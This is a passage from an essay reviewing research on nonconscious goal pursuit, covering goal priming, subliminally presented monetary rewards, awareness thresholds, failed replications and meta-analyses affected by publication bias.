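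Aarts, Custers and Veltkamp (2008) argue in *Goal priming and the affective-motivational route to nonconscious goal pursuit* that, by the same mechanism, linking a goal people already see as positive with negative feelings will stop them pursuing it when something primes it. If so, Ruth might lose interest in the chart after a month in which winning had made her colleagues dislike her, and she might not be able to say when or why.

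The handgrip result may have little to do with Ruth. Bargh's model describes a link that forms over years of choosing the same goal, while in the handgrip experiment a few minutes of seeing words together were enough. Custers and Aarts accept both routes. They suggest that a child who sees his mother smile as she eats homemade biscuits may acquire a new goal on the spot. But squeezing a handgrip slightly harder for a few seconds is very different from trying for months to beat a colleague, and the handgrip result alone doesn't show that the same process explains both.

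### Other explanations of the results

Even if the achievement words did improve performance, some psychologists would say that no goal was involved. According to James's principle, as *Smelly primes* describes it, activating the idea of an action is enough to make the action more likely, without deliberate choice or motivation. For instance, researchers have reported that people who read words related to old age walked more slowly as they left the laboratory, though presumably none of them wanted to. Reading "strive" and "master" may have made people work harder in the same way.

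The handgrip experiment suggests that a direct link from idea to action is only part of the explanation. Exertion words alone changed when people squeezed, which such a link would explain, but they increased force only when paired with positive words. Bargh's effect also grew over five minutes, which is evidence against a direct link unless ideas influence behaviour more as they fade.

Further evidence comes from Hart and Albarracín (2009), who measured how much participants generally cared about achievement and then exposed them to achievement words in four studies. In people with high achievement motivation, the words activated a goal to achieve and suppressed a goal to have fun. The words had the reverse effect in people with low achievement motivation. This suggests that the words did not simply trigger achieving, because that should have happened in both groups.

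A defender of the direct link might answer that words trigger whatever a person associates with them. For someone who was miserable at school, "achieve" may bring to mind boredom and then thoughts of doing something more fun. This could explain a lower test score. It is a weaker explanation of the studies' results on whether people resumed a task after an interruption, because going back to a task seems to require more than a passing association. So if the results are sound, a goal of some kind is the better explanation.

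Hart and Albarracín's measures also included self-report inventories. If the priming words changed people's answers, those people could tell that they were in the mood for work or for fun and were unaware only of the mood's source.

Another possibility is that participants were trying to please the experimenter. Students in psychology experiments often wonder what the experimenter is hoping for, and seven words about success in one puzzle are a fairly strong hint. Three people in Harris and colleagues' first experiment did guess the hypothesis. The fishing game seems especially open to this problem, because anyone who reads a string of words about cooperation and then decides how many fish to leave for others might reasonably conclude that the experimenter wants her to be generous.

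Experimenters can also give hints without meaning to, by sounding a little more encouraging to people they expect more from. To prevent this, Harris and colleagues had participants draw a folded and taped puzzle from a box and open it after the experimenter had left. The original report did not state where the experimenter was while students did the first puzzle.

Compliance explains the intercom experiment less well. A student who wanted to please would probably have stopped when the voice told her to, and since the camera was hidden, she had no reason to think anyone would see her carry on. She might have thought a high score would please the experimenter more than obedience would. That reasoning is rather elaborate to attribute to over half of a group, but the result could also be explained if a few students reasoned this way and the rest were enjoying themselves.

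The hardest explanation to exclude is that the students formed a conscious intention while reading. A student circles "succeed", remembers that she likes to do well at this sort of thing, and resolves to try. She then finds more words, keeps going after the signal and returns to the task after an interruption. Five minutes of waiting might even make her more eager to start. Her resolution would also produce every result that pointed to a goal rather than a merely active concept. If she didn't connect the resolution with the puzzle, she could pass the funnelled debriefing honestly.

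Custers and Aarts acknowledge that people who consciously see the words could have formed intentions at that moment, even if they later report no influence. Part of their reply is that, in most studies with subliminal primes, people who work harder tend to report more motivation, but the primes themselves do not change the reports. They infer that the primes do not work by making people conscious of being motivated. This is some evidence, but a rating given afterwards may be too crude to detect a small increase in wanting, especially in a small sample. Nobody in those experiments could read the primes, so the results do not show what students were thinking while they spent several minutes looking for the word "win". Custers and Aarts regard subliminal priming as more compelling evidence because it keeps people from knowingly reading the words, and so from forming an intention when they read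 them.

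## Rewards that people cannot see or do not feel

Experimenters can present sums of money, like words, so that people don't consciously see them. If people try harder for a large sum than for a small one when they cannot tell which is on offer, they have not simply made a conscious decision that the sum is worth the effort.

*How the Brain Translates Money into Force* (Pessiglione, 2007) tested this with 18 people who lay in a brain scanner and squeezed a handgrip to win money. On each trial, a picture of a coin, either a pound or a penny, appeared for 17, 50 or 100 milliseconds. Patterned images called masks appeared just before and after the coin to make it hard to see. Then a drawing of a thermometer appeared. The harder people squeezed, the higher the fluid rose and the larger the share of the coin they expected to keep.

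People squeezed harder for pounds whether the coin was shown for 100, 50 or 17 milliseconds. They almost always saw it at 100 milliseconds, but at the two shorter durations they said they had seen it on only about 5 per cent of trials.

The scans also showed more activity for pounds than for pennies in the ventral pallidum, a structure deep in the forebrain that responds to rewarding stimuli in rodents. This difference appeared at 100 and 50 milliseconds but not at 17. Skin conductance, which rises with arousal, showed the same pattern in the 12 people for whom the equipment worked. At 17 milliseconds, only the force of the squeeze differed between pounds and pennies.

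These people knew what their goal was. The instructions told them that the more they squeezed, the more money they would win, and they knew that every trial had a coin in it. Only the coin's value was hidden. It is as though Ruth admitted that she wanted to beat Daniel, but someone had covered his bar on the chart.

The experiment also does not show that the wanting was unfelt. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of the debate about whether fish feel pain, Mason and Lavery (2022) point out that sight and emotional feeling are separable parts of consciousness, so we can learn little about one from evidence about the other. A person who did not see the pound may still have briefly felt keen. Before people left, Pessiglione's team asked them what they had felt and intended when they saw a pound, a penny or nothing. But "nothing" covered both unseen pounds and unseen pennies, and people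 could not have been expected to remember those trials separately. A better test would have been to ask people, between each coin and each squeeze, how keen they felt.

### Objective and subjective thresholds

Whether the coins were hidden depends on which of two standards psychologists use for not seeing a stimulus. A stimulus is below the subjective threshold if people say that they did not see it or that they are only guessing. It is below the objective threshold if they do no better than chance when they have to choose what it was. The objective standard is usually harder to meet, so stimuli must be fainter or shown more briefly.

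Pessiglione applied both standards. After the handgrip task, participants saw the masked coins again and had to identify each one and say whether they had seen it or were guessing. By the subjective standard, they were unaware of the coins at both 17 and 50 milliseconds. By the objective standard, all 18 were unaware at 17 milliseconds, but only six were at 50. The other twelve mostly said they were guessing, but they were right more often than chance would predict, rather like the people with blindsight in the first section.

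The subjective standard depends on how cautious people are. Someone who glimpses the edge of a coin may say she is guessing because she isn't certain, and the instructions encouraged this by telling people to answer "seen" only when they were sure. The objective standard has the opposite fault. If people can tell coins apart unconsciously, they should guess correctly, so a researcher who drops everyone who guesses well will throw out some of the cases she is looking for.

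Awareness tests are also noisy, and David Shanks explained the consequences in *Regressive Research* (2017). Researchers often test everybody's awareness, keep the people who scored near chance, and look for an effect in that group. But some of those people could see the stimulus and were just unlucky on the test.

Suppose that 100 people can each pick the right coin 60 per cent of the time, and each takes a test with 40 questions. They will average 24 correct answers, but about 13 of them will get 20 or fewer by chance. Those 13 will average about 19, or 47 per cent, so a researcher who looked only at them would conclude that they couldn't see the coins. But they can see the coins as well as everyone else, and would average 24 if she tested them again. If seeing a pound makes people squeeze harder, these 13 will squeeze harder for pounds, and she will report an unconscious effect in people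 who were partly aware.

This is a case of regression to the mean, the tendency of people chosen for an extreme score to get a more ordinary one next time. Using a longer test, or giving a second test to the people selected by the first, reduces the problem.

The artefact threatens Pessiglione's brain result more than his grip result. Each person answered 60 questions at each duration, and by my reckoning of his criterion, someone could get 37 right (62 per cent) and still count as guessing at chance. But at 17 milliseconds everyone met that criterion, so no one was excluded, and people still squeezed harder for pounds. The evidence that hidden coins affect the brain is weaker. Pessiglione reports that the pallidum responded more to pounds even where people guessed at chance, but that analysis combines the 17-millisecond trials, which showed no significant difference by themselves, with the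 50-millisecond trials of the six people who happened to meet the criterion.

### How hidden money changes effort

Later experiments suggest how large such effects are. In *Effort responses to suboptimal reward cues are related to striatal dopaminergic functioning*, Pas, Custers and colleagues (2014) had students press a key 25 times within three and a half seconds to win one cent or ten. When the students could see the coin, they took an average of 3.10 seconds for ten cents and 3.78 for one cent. When the coin appeared for only 17 milliseconds, they took 3.20 seconds for ten cents and 3.22 for one. The difference with the briefly shown coin was less than 1 per cent and only just reached statistical significance.

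Pas and colleagues think the visible coins made such a large difference mainly because students hardly tried for a visible cent. When they couldn't see the coin, they tapped nearly as fast as they did for a visible ten cents, whichever coin it was. The hidden value therefore added very little to the effort they made just from knowing there was something to win. The researchers did not check whether these students could see the briefly shown coins, but relied on a test from an earlier experiment.

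Hidden rewards sometimes have as large an effect as visible ones. Erik Bijleveld and colleagues, in *Distinct neural responses to conscious versus unconscious monetary reward cues* (2014), gave people a mental-rotation task and found that valuable coins improved performance as much when they were hidden as when they were visible. Only visible coins engaged the ventral striatum, a region involved in anticipating rewards, and several areas involved in doing the task.

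This result is hard to reconcile with Pessiglione's conclusion that seen and unseen money motivate people through the same brain region. Bijleveld and colleagues infer that the brain pursues the two kinds of reward in vastly different ways. But a scanner can miss a weak response, and if the hidden coins improved performance, something in the brain must have responded to them. The behavioural results of the two experiments are consistent, but the mechanism remains unclear.

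Zedelius, Veling and Aarts (2012), in *When unconscious rewards boost cognitive task performance inefficiently*, tested whether people use a hidden reward sensibly. They asked 41 students to remember lists of five words for one cent or 50, and told them before each list whether they could actually win the coin. When the coins were visible, the students did best when they could win 50 cents. When the coins were hidden, they remembered more for 50 cents than for one cent on trials where they could win nothing.

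If that result is right, the hidden coin prompted the students to try harder even when they knew that remembering the words could not earn them money. Someone who wants money normally has no reason to do that. The result is shaky, however. Zedelius and colleagues had predicted that hidden 50-cent coins would improve memory overall, but the coins did not. The effect on the unwinnable trials was modest (p = 0.04), and 25 other people, rather than these students, took the test of whether the coins were visible.

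*Splitting Motivation* describes an experiment that flashed a coin, hidden from awareness, to one side of people's visual field, so that it reached one half of the brain first. A more valuable coin made people squeeze harder, but only with the hand which that half controls. If a person wants a pound, we would expect her desire to affect both hands. An effect confined to one hand looks more like a boost to one part of the motor system than a desire of hers, although she was squeezing in the first place because she had a conscious goal of winning money.

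### Learning from hidden cues

People in these experiments already knew what a pound was worth. It would be more impressive if they could learn the value of something they had never consciously seen.

In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) claimed that people can learn from rewards and punishments which response to make to symbols they cannot consciously see. This kind of learning from consequences is called instrumental conditioning. Twenty people were shown unfamiliar symbols for 33 or 50 milliseconds, between masking images. After each symbol, they chose between a safe response, which won nothing, and a risky one. The risky response won a pound after one symbol, lost a pound after another, and did neither after a third. The researchers encouraged people to follow their intuition.

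People won £7.50, whereas guessing would have earned them nothing on average. By the end they chose correctly about 63 per cent of the time. When they saw the symbols unmasked, they preferred the ones that had won them money, though no one recognised any of them.

The researchers compared these choices with a simple model called Q-learning. After each risky choice, the model updates the value of the symbol:

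new value = old value + α × (outcome − old value).

The part in brackets is the prediction error, which is how much better or worse the outcome was than expected, and α is the speed of learning. If α is 0.2 and a symbol starts at zero, one win of £1 raises its value to £0.20 and a second raises it to £0.36. Activity in the ventral striatum followed the model's values and prediction errors. The calculation doesn't require knowing the rule that links symbols to outcomes, so the researchers suggested that the brain can do it unconsciously.

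To check awareness, the researchers flashed two masked symbols three seconds apart and asked people whether they were the same or different. People were right 48 per cent of the time, no better than chance. But this test may have been harder than the learning task. Someone who glimpsed a quarter of the symbols and guessed otherwise could choose correctly on about 63 per cent of learning trials. On the awareness test, she would have to glimpse both symbols to be sure whether they differed. That would happen on only one trial in sixteen, so she would score about 53 per cent, which would take a great many trials to distinguish from chance. However, people who had glimpsed that many symbols should have recognised some of them afterwards, which counts against this explanation.

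*Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning* (Mastropasqua and Turatto, 2015) reported a similar result with masked arrows. By the end, students accepted a gamble about 65 per cent of the time after the winning arrow and 40 per cent after the losing one. When a flash elsewhere on the screen drew their attention away just before the arrow, they learned nothing. The researchers had dropped four of the 25 students in the first experiment for doing too well on a visibility test. Shanks warned about this kind of selection, although the remaining 21 scored close to chance on it.

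Other researchers then checked awareness more closely and did not find such learning. In *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022) asked people after every choice, rather than once at the end, whether the symbol was symmetrical and whether they had any confidence in their answer. Even a hunch counted as confidence. The researchers treated people as aware on trials where they were both correct and confident.

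The researchers also recorded people's heartbeats. The heart slows more after a loss than after a win, but only when the person can learn something about her choice from the outcome. On trials where people were aware of the symbol, their hearts slowed more after losses. On the other trials, the hearts of the 27 people analysed responded the same way to wins and losses. Everyone could see the wins and losses, so they had most likely not connected them with the hidden symbols.

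New learning may be too demanding a test of hidden cues. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, used an easier one. They first trained people with visible symbols, each of which led to one of two ice creams. People had to take the ice cream that was worth a point and decline the other, and after 400 trials they were almost never wrong. The experimenters then changed which ice cream was worth a point. After the change, the trained response was still correct for half the symbols and wrong for the other half.

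With visible symbols, old habits led to mistakes. People were right 86 per cent of the time when the habit still worked, but only 67 per cent when they had to pass on something they were used to taking, and 54 per cent when they had to take something they were used to passing on. With masked symbols, people were right on about 56 per cent of the trials that called for passing and about 45 per cent of those that called for taking, whichever response they had learned. We would expect this if people couldn't tell the symbols apart and tended to pass when in doubt, following neither their habits nor the new instructions.

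Höhmann and colleagues registered their main analyses in advance, though they later changed the statistical model. They recruited 100 people and analysed 75, excluding 18 who had been aware of too many masked symbols. Shanks's artefact can't easily explain the outcome, since any aware people who remained in the sample would have made an apparent unconscious effect more likely.

A defender of unconscious habits could object that the masks kept the symbols from influencing the brain at all. The experimenters used the subjective threshold partly to avoid this, because it allows longer exposures. Pale grey symbols were shown for an average of 146 milliseconds. Another possible objection is that telling people to trust their gut feelings is a poor way to bring out a habit. Even so, 400 rounds of training is far more than most priming experiments provide.

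These results fit with the handgrip results if hidden cues can adjust what people are already trying to do but cannot easily help them learn what to do or determine which response they make. Höhmann and colleagues cite a similar proposal by Ansorge and colleagues, that an unseen cue guides behaviour only if it fits a goal or plan the person already has. This does not count against Bargh's model as it applies to Ruth, who can see the chart, but it makes it harder to believe that a chart she never noticed could make her start competing.

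### Rewards without a felt effect

People may also work for a reward that they can identify but do not feel. The usual evidence comes from drug users. In *The Reinforcing and Subjective Effects of Morphine in Post-Addicts* (1991), R. J. Lamb and colleagues studied five volunteers who had used heroin. A volunteer could earn an injection by pressing a lever about 3,000 times in 45 minutes. Each week, the injections contained either a placebo or one fixed dose of morphine. The volunteers lost interest in working for the placebo but kept working for morphine, even at a low dose from which they reported no more effect than from the placebo. In 1992, Marian Fischman and Richard Foltin described something similar with low doses of cocaine.

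Habit or hope alone can't explain this, because both should have kept the volunteers pressing for the placebo too. The low dose must have affected them somehow. But a questionnaire given to five people can't easily rule out a slight feeling of ease that nobody thought worth reporting.

The volunteers were also aware of much more than the phrase "unconscious reward" suggests. They knew they were pressing a lever to get an injection that might contain morphine. If their reports were accurate, they felt no pleasure or other effect once the drug arrived. But that doesn't show how they felt while pressing, since a person can long for a drink all afternoon and then feel nothing from it.

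The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has a theory that separates "liking", the pleasure reaction to a reward, from "wanting", the pull that a reward or a reminder of it exerts. He puts both words in quotation marks because he means brain processes that can occur with or without conscious feelings. "Wanting" in this sense also doesn't require an idea of an outcome or a belief that it would be good. Ruth might find herself going into the kitchen to look at the chart even when she knows that looking will only annoy her.

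Berridge's evidence comes largely from rats, whose faces show roughly how they react to a taste. They lick their lips at sugar and gape at something bitter, much as human babies do. Berridge and Terry Robinson found that rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical messenger important for motivation, would starve beside a full bowl of food, yet still licked their lips when someone put sugar in their mouths. When Berridge and Elliot Valenstein electrically stimulated part of the hypothalamus, rats ate eagerly but showed no more sign of enjoying the food than they did without the stimulation.

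So "wanting" and "liking" can occur separately in rats, and the same may be true of Lamb's human volunteers, whose dose may have been enough to sustain "wanting" but too small to produce pleasure. Some philosophers have built theories of desire on reward systems like these. But the rat experiments cannot show that "wanting" is unfelt, because rats cannot report what they feel. *Prelude to Passion* (Childress, Ehrman and colleagues, 2008), a brain-scanning study, found that pictures of drugs and sex activated people's reward circuits even when masks kept them from recognising the pictures. Such a response may be an early step towards wanting something, but brain activity alone doesn't show that the person wanted anything yet.

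In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior and Judgments of Value*, Piotr Winkielman, Berridge and Julia Wilbarger (2005) tested whether faces that people did not consciously see could change how much they drank. Students judged whether faces were male or female. Just before each face, another one, smiling or angry, flashed up for about a sixtieth of a second. The students then poured themselves a fruit drink. Thirsty students poured and drank more after hidden smiling faces than after hidden angry ones, but reported no difference in mood. The hidden faces made much less difference to students who weren't thirsty.

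This experiment had only about forty students and a second had about thirty, and the researchers divided them by both thirst and the faces they saw, so each group was very small. Winkielman and Yekaterina Gogolushko reported in 2018 that briefly shown emotional faces again affected how much people drank. This is some support, though Winkielman also ran the original study.

The mood ratings suggest that the smiles didn't simply cheer people up, but a general question about mood may not detect a slight change, and it doesn't measure whether people felt a desire to drink. In the second experiment, which measured that desire more directly, students took a sip and then said how much they would pay for the drink and how much more of it they wanted. Thirsty students gave higher answers to both questions after smiles than after frowns. They didn't know that they had seen a smile or that it had affected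 them, but they could report that they wanted the drink.

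## Replications and meta-analyses of priming

From 2012 onwards, several groups of psychologists repeated some of the best-known experiments with visible words and did not get the original results. These experiments ought to be easier to repeat than those with hidden coins, because researchers don't have to prove that people could not see a cue.

### Three failed replications

The most famous of the original studies used words associated with old age. In 1996, Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported that students who had unscrambled sentences containing words such as "grey", "bingo" and "wrinkle" took about a second longer to walk down a corridor than students who had read neutral words. Each of their two walking experiments had 30 students, and someone in the corridor timed them with a hidden stopwatch.

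In 2012, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment on whether reading words about old age makes people walk more slowly. They tested 120 people in Brussels, timing them with infrared beams instead of a stopwatch, and found that the words made no difference to walking speed. In a second experiment, ten experimenters tested 50 people. The researchers led half of the experimenters to expect people who read the old-age words to walk slowly, and the other half to expect them to walk fast. When timed with the beams, people who read the words walked more slowly only if the experimenter expected them to. Expecting people to walk fast did not speed them up, so Doyen and colleagues thought the slowing required both the words and the expectation.

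The achievement words from Bargh's 2001 experiments are more relevant to goals. Harris and colleagues tried twice to reproduce their effect on puzzle scores. In the first attempt, with 98 people, those who had read achievement words did worse on average than those who had not. The second, with 66 people, added the five-minute delay that had strengthened the effect in Bargh's laboratory, but again the words did not improve performance.

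The third failure concerned a 1998 report by Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg that people did better on a trivia quiz after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. In 2013, David Shanks and colleagues published nine experiments on this effect, involving 475 people, and did not find it in any of them. Offering money did improve people's scores, so the quizzes could register extra effort. Twenty-three laboratories repeated the professor experiment in 2018, following a single agreed plan, with almost 4,500 people. The two groups' scores differed by 0.14 of a percentage point.

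In 2012, Daniel Kahneman, who had written enthusiastically about priming in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, sent an open letter to priming researchers. He called their field "the poster child for doubts about the integrity of psychological research" and urged them to check one another's results.

These doubts don't extend to every kind of priming. *Priming of Social Distance* notes that hundreds of laboratories have replicated the finding that people recognise a word faster just after reading a related one. Experimenters can test the same person on many related and unrelated pairs of words, so differences between people matter little. A goal-priming experiment usually gets only one score from each person, so large differences in people's skill at puzzles, for example, can obscure the effect of the prime.

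### What small samples do to a literature

A single failed replication doesn't show that an effect is unreal, because small experiments often miss real effects. An experiment's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Suppose achievement words improve puzzle scores with a d of 0.35, and an experimenter tests 30 people who read them and 30 who don't. She has only about a 27 per cent chance of getting a statistically significant result. She would need about 130 people in each group to raise that to 80 per cent, the level psychologists conventionally aim for.

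By this reckoning, Harris and colleagues' experiments were also too small. If their groups were equal in size and the true effect was 0.35, the first attempt had about a 40 per cent chance of detecting it and the second less than 30 per cent, so the chance that both would miss it was more than 40 per cent. The first attempt's result was in the opposite direction to the one predicted, which would happen only about one time in 25 with a true effect of 0.35. It is therefore better evidence against an effect of that size than its lack of significance suggests.

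Low power does more harm when journals prefer significant results. With 30 people in each group, the observed difference must reach about d = 0.52 to be significant. Suppose 100 laboratories run the experiment and the true effect is 0.35. About 27 will get a significant result, and if only those 27 publish, the average published effect will be close to 0.7, twice the true value.

If the priming words have no effect, two or three of the 100 laboratories will still get a significant result in the predicted direction by chance, and their effects will average about 0.6. So someone who reads only the published articles will see similar results whether the true effect is moderate or zero. The two cases differ in the number of unpublished failures, which she cannot see.

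This also misleads researchers who try to replicate the work. A researcher who trusts the published effect size of 0.7 will calculate that 34 people per group are enough. If the true effect is 0.35, she will fail to detect it about seven times in ten.

Researchers can also make a result statistically significant without hiding a whole study, through the choices they make in analysing the data. Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, give two examples. One team left out four students whose exam grades were unusual, and another took the square root of the money each employee had raised before comparing the groups. Either decision may have been sensible, but a reader cannot tell whether the researchers made it before or after looking at the data. Preregistration is meant to make this clear by having researchers file a dated plan of their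 methods and analysis before they start.

### The large meta-analyses

A meta-analysis pools many studies, so it can detect an effect that each study was too small to detect reliably. In *From Primed Concepts to Action*, Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016) pooled studies of priming with words connected to behaviours and goals. According to a summary of the work, *On Priming Action* (2016), they combined 352 effects from 133 studies, and the average effect was 0.33 or 0.35, depending on the statistical model. They judged that the preference for publishing positive results had biased this average only minimally.

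*The nonconscious cessation of affiliative motivation* reports a replication of work on people's motivation to be with others. It says that the small average effect probably means earlier studies overestimated the effects, and that only fairly large studies can be expected to reproduce them.

*Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) includes most of Weingarten's data and much more, including studies whose primes were pictures or words that do not name a behaviour, such as "church". Across 862 effects from 351 studies, the average effect was again moderate, at 0.37. The two meta-analyses have similar results partly because they share so many studies.

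Dai and colleagues looked for publication bias and found some. Published effects were larger than unpublished ones, and small studies reported larger effects than big ones did, as we would expect if small studies with weak results went unpublished. They then estimated the average effect again under various assumptions about the bias:

| What the estimate covers or assumes | Average d |
|---|---|
| All effects, no correction | 0.37 |
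| Effects from unpublished reports only | 0.26 |
| Correction for small studies, milder version | 0.29 |
| Correction for small studies, stricter version | 0.15 |
| Severe selection of significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
| Severe selection of significant results in the predicted direction | 0.03 |
| Preregistered effects only | 0.02 |

The corrections for small studies estimate the result of a perfectly precise study by extending the trend from imprecise studies to precise ones. The selection models estimate the full set of results, on the assumption that researchers or journals suppress certain ones.

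Dai and colleagues conclude that priming is real and survives the best available corrections. They prefer the estimate of 0.27 to that of 0.03 because the literature contains both negative and positive effects, which suggests to them that researchers publish significant results in both directions. They also used a newer method that allows for several effects from the same study. With this method, the average effect was still 0.14 assuming that significant results in either direction were 10,000 times more likely to be published, and it stayed above zero assuming severe selection in the predicted direction alone.

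This defence has some merit, but the choice between 0.27 and 0.03 matters a great deal, and the reason given for that choice is weak. A psychologist who predicts that "strive" will raise test scores has much more reason to publish a rise than a fall. The fact that some effects are negative doesn't show that she would be equally keen to publish both. Assuming severe selection in one direction may be too harsh, but it is closer to how a believer in the effect would behave.

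The preregistered figure is the most worrying, because preregistration limits the choices that can inflate a result. Dai and colleagues say that it rests on too few effects to be decisive, only 13 from three reports. They add that most of these studies were replications, and that replicators also make choices that could hide a real effect. Journals may also prefer failed replications to successful ones. These objections are fair, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the preregistered effects runs from −0.20 to 0.24, which excludes an average as high as 0.37. Shanks and Vadillo describe a similar pattern in a separate meta-analysis of money priming, where 62 per cent of ordinary studies had positive results but only 11 per cent of preregistered ones did.

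*Priming*, a post on the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog Replication Index, attacks Dai and colleagues' conclusion more broadly. The post says that two psychology journals were not interested in publishing a critique. One of its better arguments is that we need a prediction interval, not just an average above zero, to know what to expect from the next experiment. A prediction interval allows for differences between studies as well as uncertainty about the average, and Dai and colleagues did not report one.

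Their main model implies that true effects vary from study to study with a standard deviation of about 0.4. If the effects follow a bell curve around 0.37, we can estimate that 95 per cent of them lie between about −0.4 and 1.15, and that nearly one in five is below zero. A new priming experiment with an untried cue is therefore fairly likely, but not certain, to show a positive effect. The chance is lower if publication bias has inflated the average.

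Schimmack also complains on his blog that nobody can say which procedure in the collection works reliably. Similarly, a meta-analysis of all medicines might find a modest average benefit without showing a doctor which one to prescribe. This is a strong objection to calling the phenomenon robust, though it doesn't show that no procedure works.

### Original laboratories and independent ones

In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect of priming only from close replications, which follow the original method as nearly as possible. They found 70 such replications, covering 49 findings. The original studies had 63 participants on average and a mean effect of 0.72, which is about what selective publication of small studies would produce. The replications had 434 participants on average, though half had 126 or fewer,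 and 66 of the 70 found a smaller effect than the original.

The results depended heavily on who did the replication. When the team included at least one of the original researchers, 12 of 18 replications were significant in the original direction, with an average d of 0.40. None of the 52 replications by independent teams was significant in that direction, and their average d was 0.002, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.03.

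Low power cannot explain this. Even if each independent team had only a 27 per cent chance of success, as in the example above, about 14 of the 52 should have succeeded. The typical replication was also twice as big as the one in that example. If the words and pictures had no effect, we would expect about one success by chance, and it would not be surprising to see none.

The reason the original researchers did so much better is less clear. They may know something about getting the effect that their articles leave out. They may also be less likely to publish a failure to repeat their own finding, or more inclined to analyse the data in the way that favours it. Doyen's second experiment suggests that experimenters who expect an effect may also behave in ways that help to produce it. We can't tell from Mac Giolla and colleagues' comparison how much each of these contributed, but only the first,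 unreported knowledge of how to get the effect, gives any reason to think that the cue itself affects people.

Psychological findings usually replicate more often than this. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. For 151 of them (55 per cent), the replication found a significant result in the original pattern. The comparison is imperfect because sceptics may have chosen to repeat the priming studies that looked most doubtful. But if priming findings were about as sound as those 274 claims, this selection would have to be very strong to produce no successes in 52 attempts.

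Mac Giolla and colleagues searched the literature in 2020 and found replications dating from 1996 to 2019, so their review may not reflect more recent work. The review also covers social priming generally, including words about old people and money as well as achievement, so it is stronger evidence against the general idea that brief exposure to a concept changes behaviour than against the narrower idea that a cue can activate a goal someone already has.

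Others besides Harris and colleagues have tested the narrower idea directly. Baruch Eitam and colleagues reported in 2008 that people who read achievement words were better at learning hidden patterns in a task. The Reproducibility Project, a large effort to repeat psychological experiments, included a preregistered replication of one of these studies with high statistical power. According to Shanks and Vadillo, the replication failed.

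A multi-laboratory study has also tested how priming affects judgement rather than behaviour. In 1979, Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer reported that people who unscrambled sentences about hostile acts then judged a man called Donald to be more hostile. When more than twenty laboratories repeated this in 2018, mostly hostile sentences raised ratings of Donald's hostility by only 0.08 of a point, and a second measure moved slightly the other way. This matters for goal priming because Bargh's third experiment in 2001 relied on a similar effect, in which achievement words changed how students judged a stranger. If the effect on judgements is this small, it is less clear what that experiment was comparing when the effect on judgements faded and the effect on puzzle scores grew.

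### Photographs in call centres

Some of the largest reported effects come from workplaces, where the organisational psychologist Gary Latham and his colleagues have tested whether pictures can motivate employees. In one experiment, Amanda Shantz and Latham gave some call-centre fund-raisers material that included a photograph of a woman winning a race. These employees raised nearly 30 per cent more money than those who did not get the photograph.

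In 2021, Xiao Chen, Latham and colleagues published a meta-analysis of goal-priming studies. The average effect size was about 0.45 overall, 0.68 for the eight effects from the field, and 0.42 for those from the laboratory. If this is right, priming works best where people have a real job to do. That would fit Bargh's theory, since an employee who has been trying to reach targets for years should have a stronger goal for a cue to activate than a student who has just been given a word puzzle.

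Shanks and Vadillo found that Chen and colleagues had left out several field experiments and had included a study that asked commuters at a station to think of uses for a coat hanger. Their corrected set had 13 effects from 683 people, and the average effect hardly changed, at 0.64. But smaller studies tended to find much larger effects. An experiment with ten people in each group found an effect of 0.95, and one with groups of 18 and 19 found 1.61. The two largest comparisons, both of election canvassers and with more than 50 people per group, found effects of 0.27 and 0.06.

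Small studies could show larger effects without any bias if researchers did pilot work and then recruited more people when they expected a small effect. Shanks and Vadillo saw no sign of such piloting. In most of the studies, the researchers had recruited as many employees as they could. The type of picture and the delay before researchers measured performance did not account for the pattern either. Canvassers may still respond differently from telephone fund-raisers, and 13 effects are too few to be sure.

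Shanks and Vadillo then chose two correction methods that had performed acceptably in simulations of similar data. One reduced the average to 0.30, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.70. The other gave −0.71, which would mean that the pictures made people work much worse. They rightly disregard the minus sign, because it's much more likely that the method overcorrected. They claim only that nobody has yet shown workplace priming to be real.

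The original figure of 0.68 is also implausible because it implies that a picture of a runner motivates employees twice as much as telling them what to aim for. Shanks and Vadillo cite a meta-analysis of 384 effects which found that openly setting people a goal changes their behaviour by about 0.34. The comparison is rough, since those studies covered many kinds of behaviour besides work, but an effect as large as 0.68 would still need strong evidence, and groups of 30 people, the average here, are too small to provide it.

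### The defence from context

Defenders of priming can answer failed replications without disputing the data. In 2014, Joseph Cesario and, separately, Wolfgang Stroebe and Fritz Strack argued that priming depends heavily on context. As Mac Giolla and colleagues present the argument, nobody yet knows all the conditions an effect requires, so a failed replication may mean that the original finding was false or that some condition was missing.

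This is reasonable as far as it goes, and Bargh's theory implies something like it. The chart in the kitchen affects Ruth because she has spent years competing over results. A colleague who went to a school without marks might walk past it every day without working a minute longer, and that would be no evidence against the theory. The same word can also mean different things to different people. One of Bargh's old-age words was "Florida", which might suggest retirement to a student in New York and beaches to a student in Brussels. For this reason, following the original procedure exactly can sometimes make a replication worse. (Doyen and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking people what they associated with old age before choosing their words.)

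Bargh replied to Doyen in 2012, in posts on the website of *Psychology Today*. He said the experimenter in his study had not known which words each student received, so expectations could not have produced the result. He also said other laboratories had already obtained the effect. Cesario and colleagues, for example, had reported in 2006 that old-age primes slowed people who liked the elderly and sped up people who disliked them.

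Cesario's study is a conceptual replication, meaning that it changed the original in an important way. Such studies can develop a theory, but they are poor at exposing a false one, because researchers can count a success as support and blame a failure on the change they made. Cesario's result also makes the theory harder to refute if researchers use it only after the fact, since both slower and faster walking can then count as successes. A good test would be to measure attitudes to old people in advance and predict who will slow down. Researchers should also predict other effects of context in advance. Mac Giolla and colleagues ask the original researchers to specify the conditions under which an effect should occur, and until they do, no failed replication can count against their claims.

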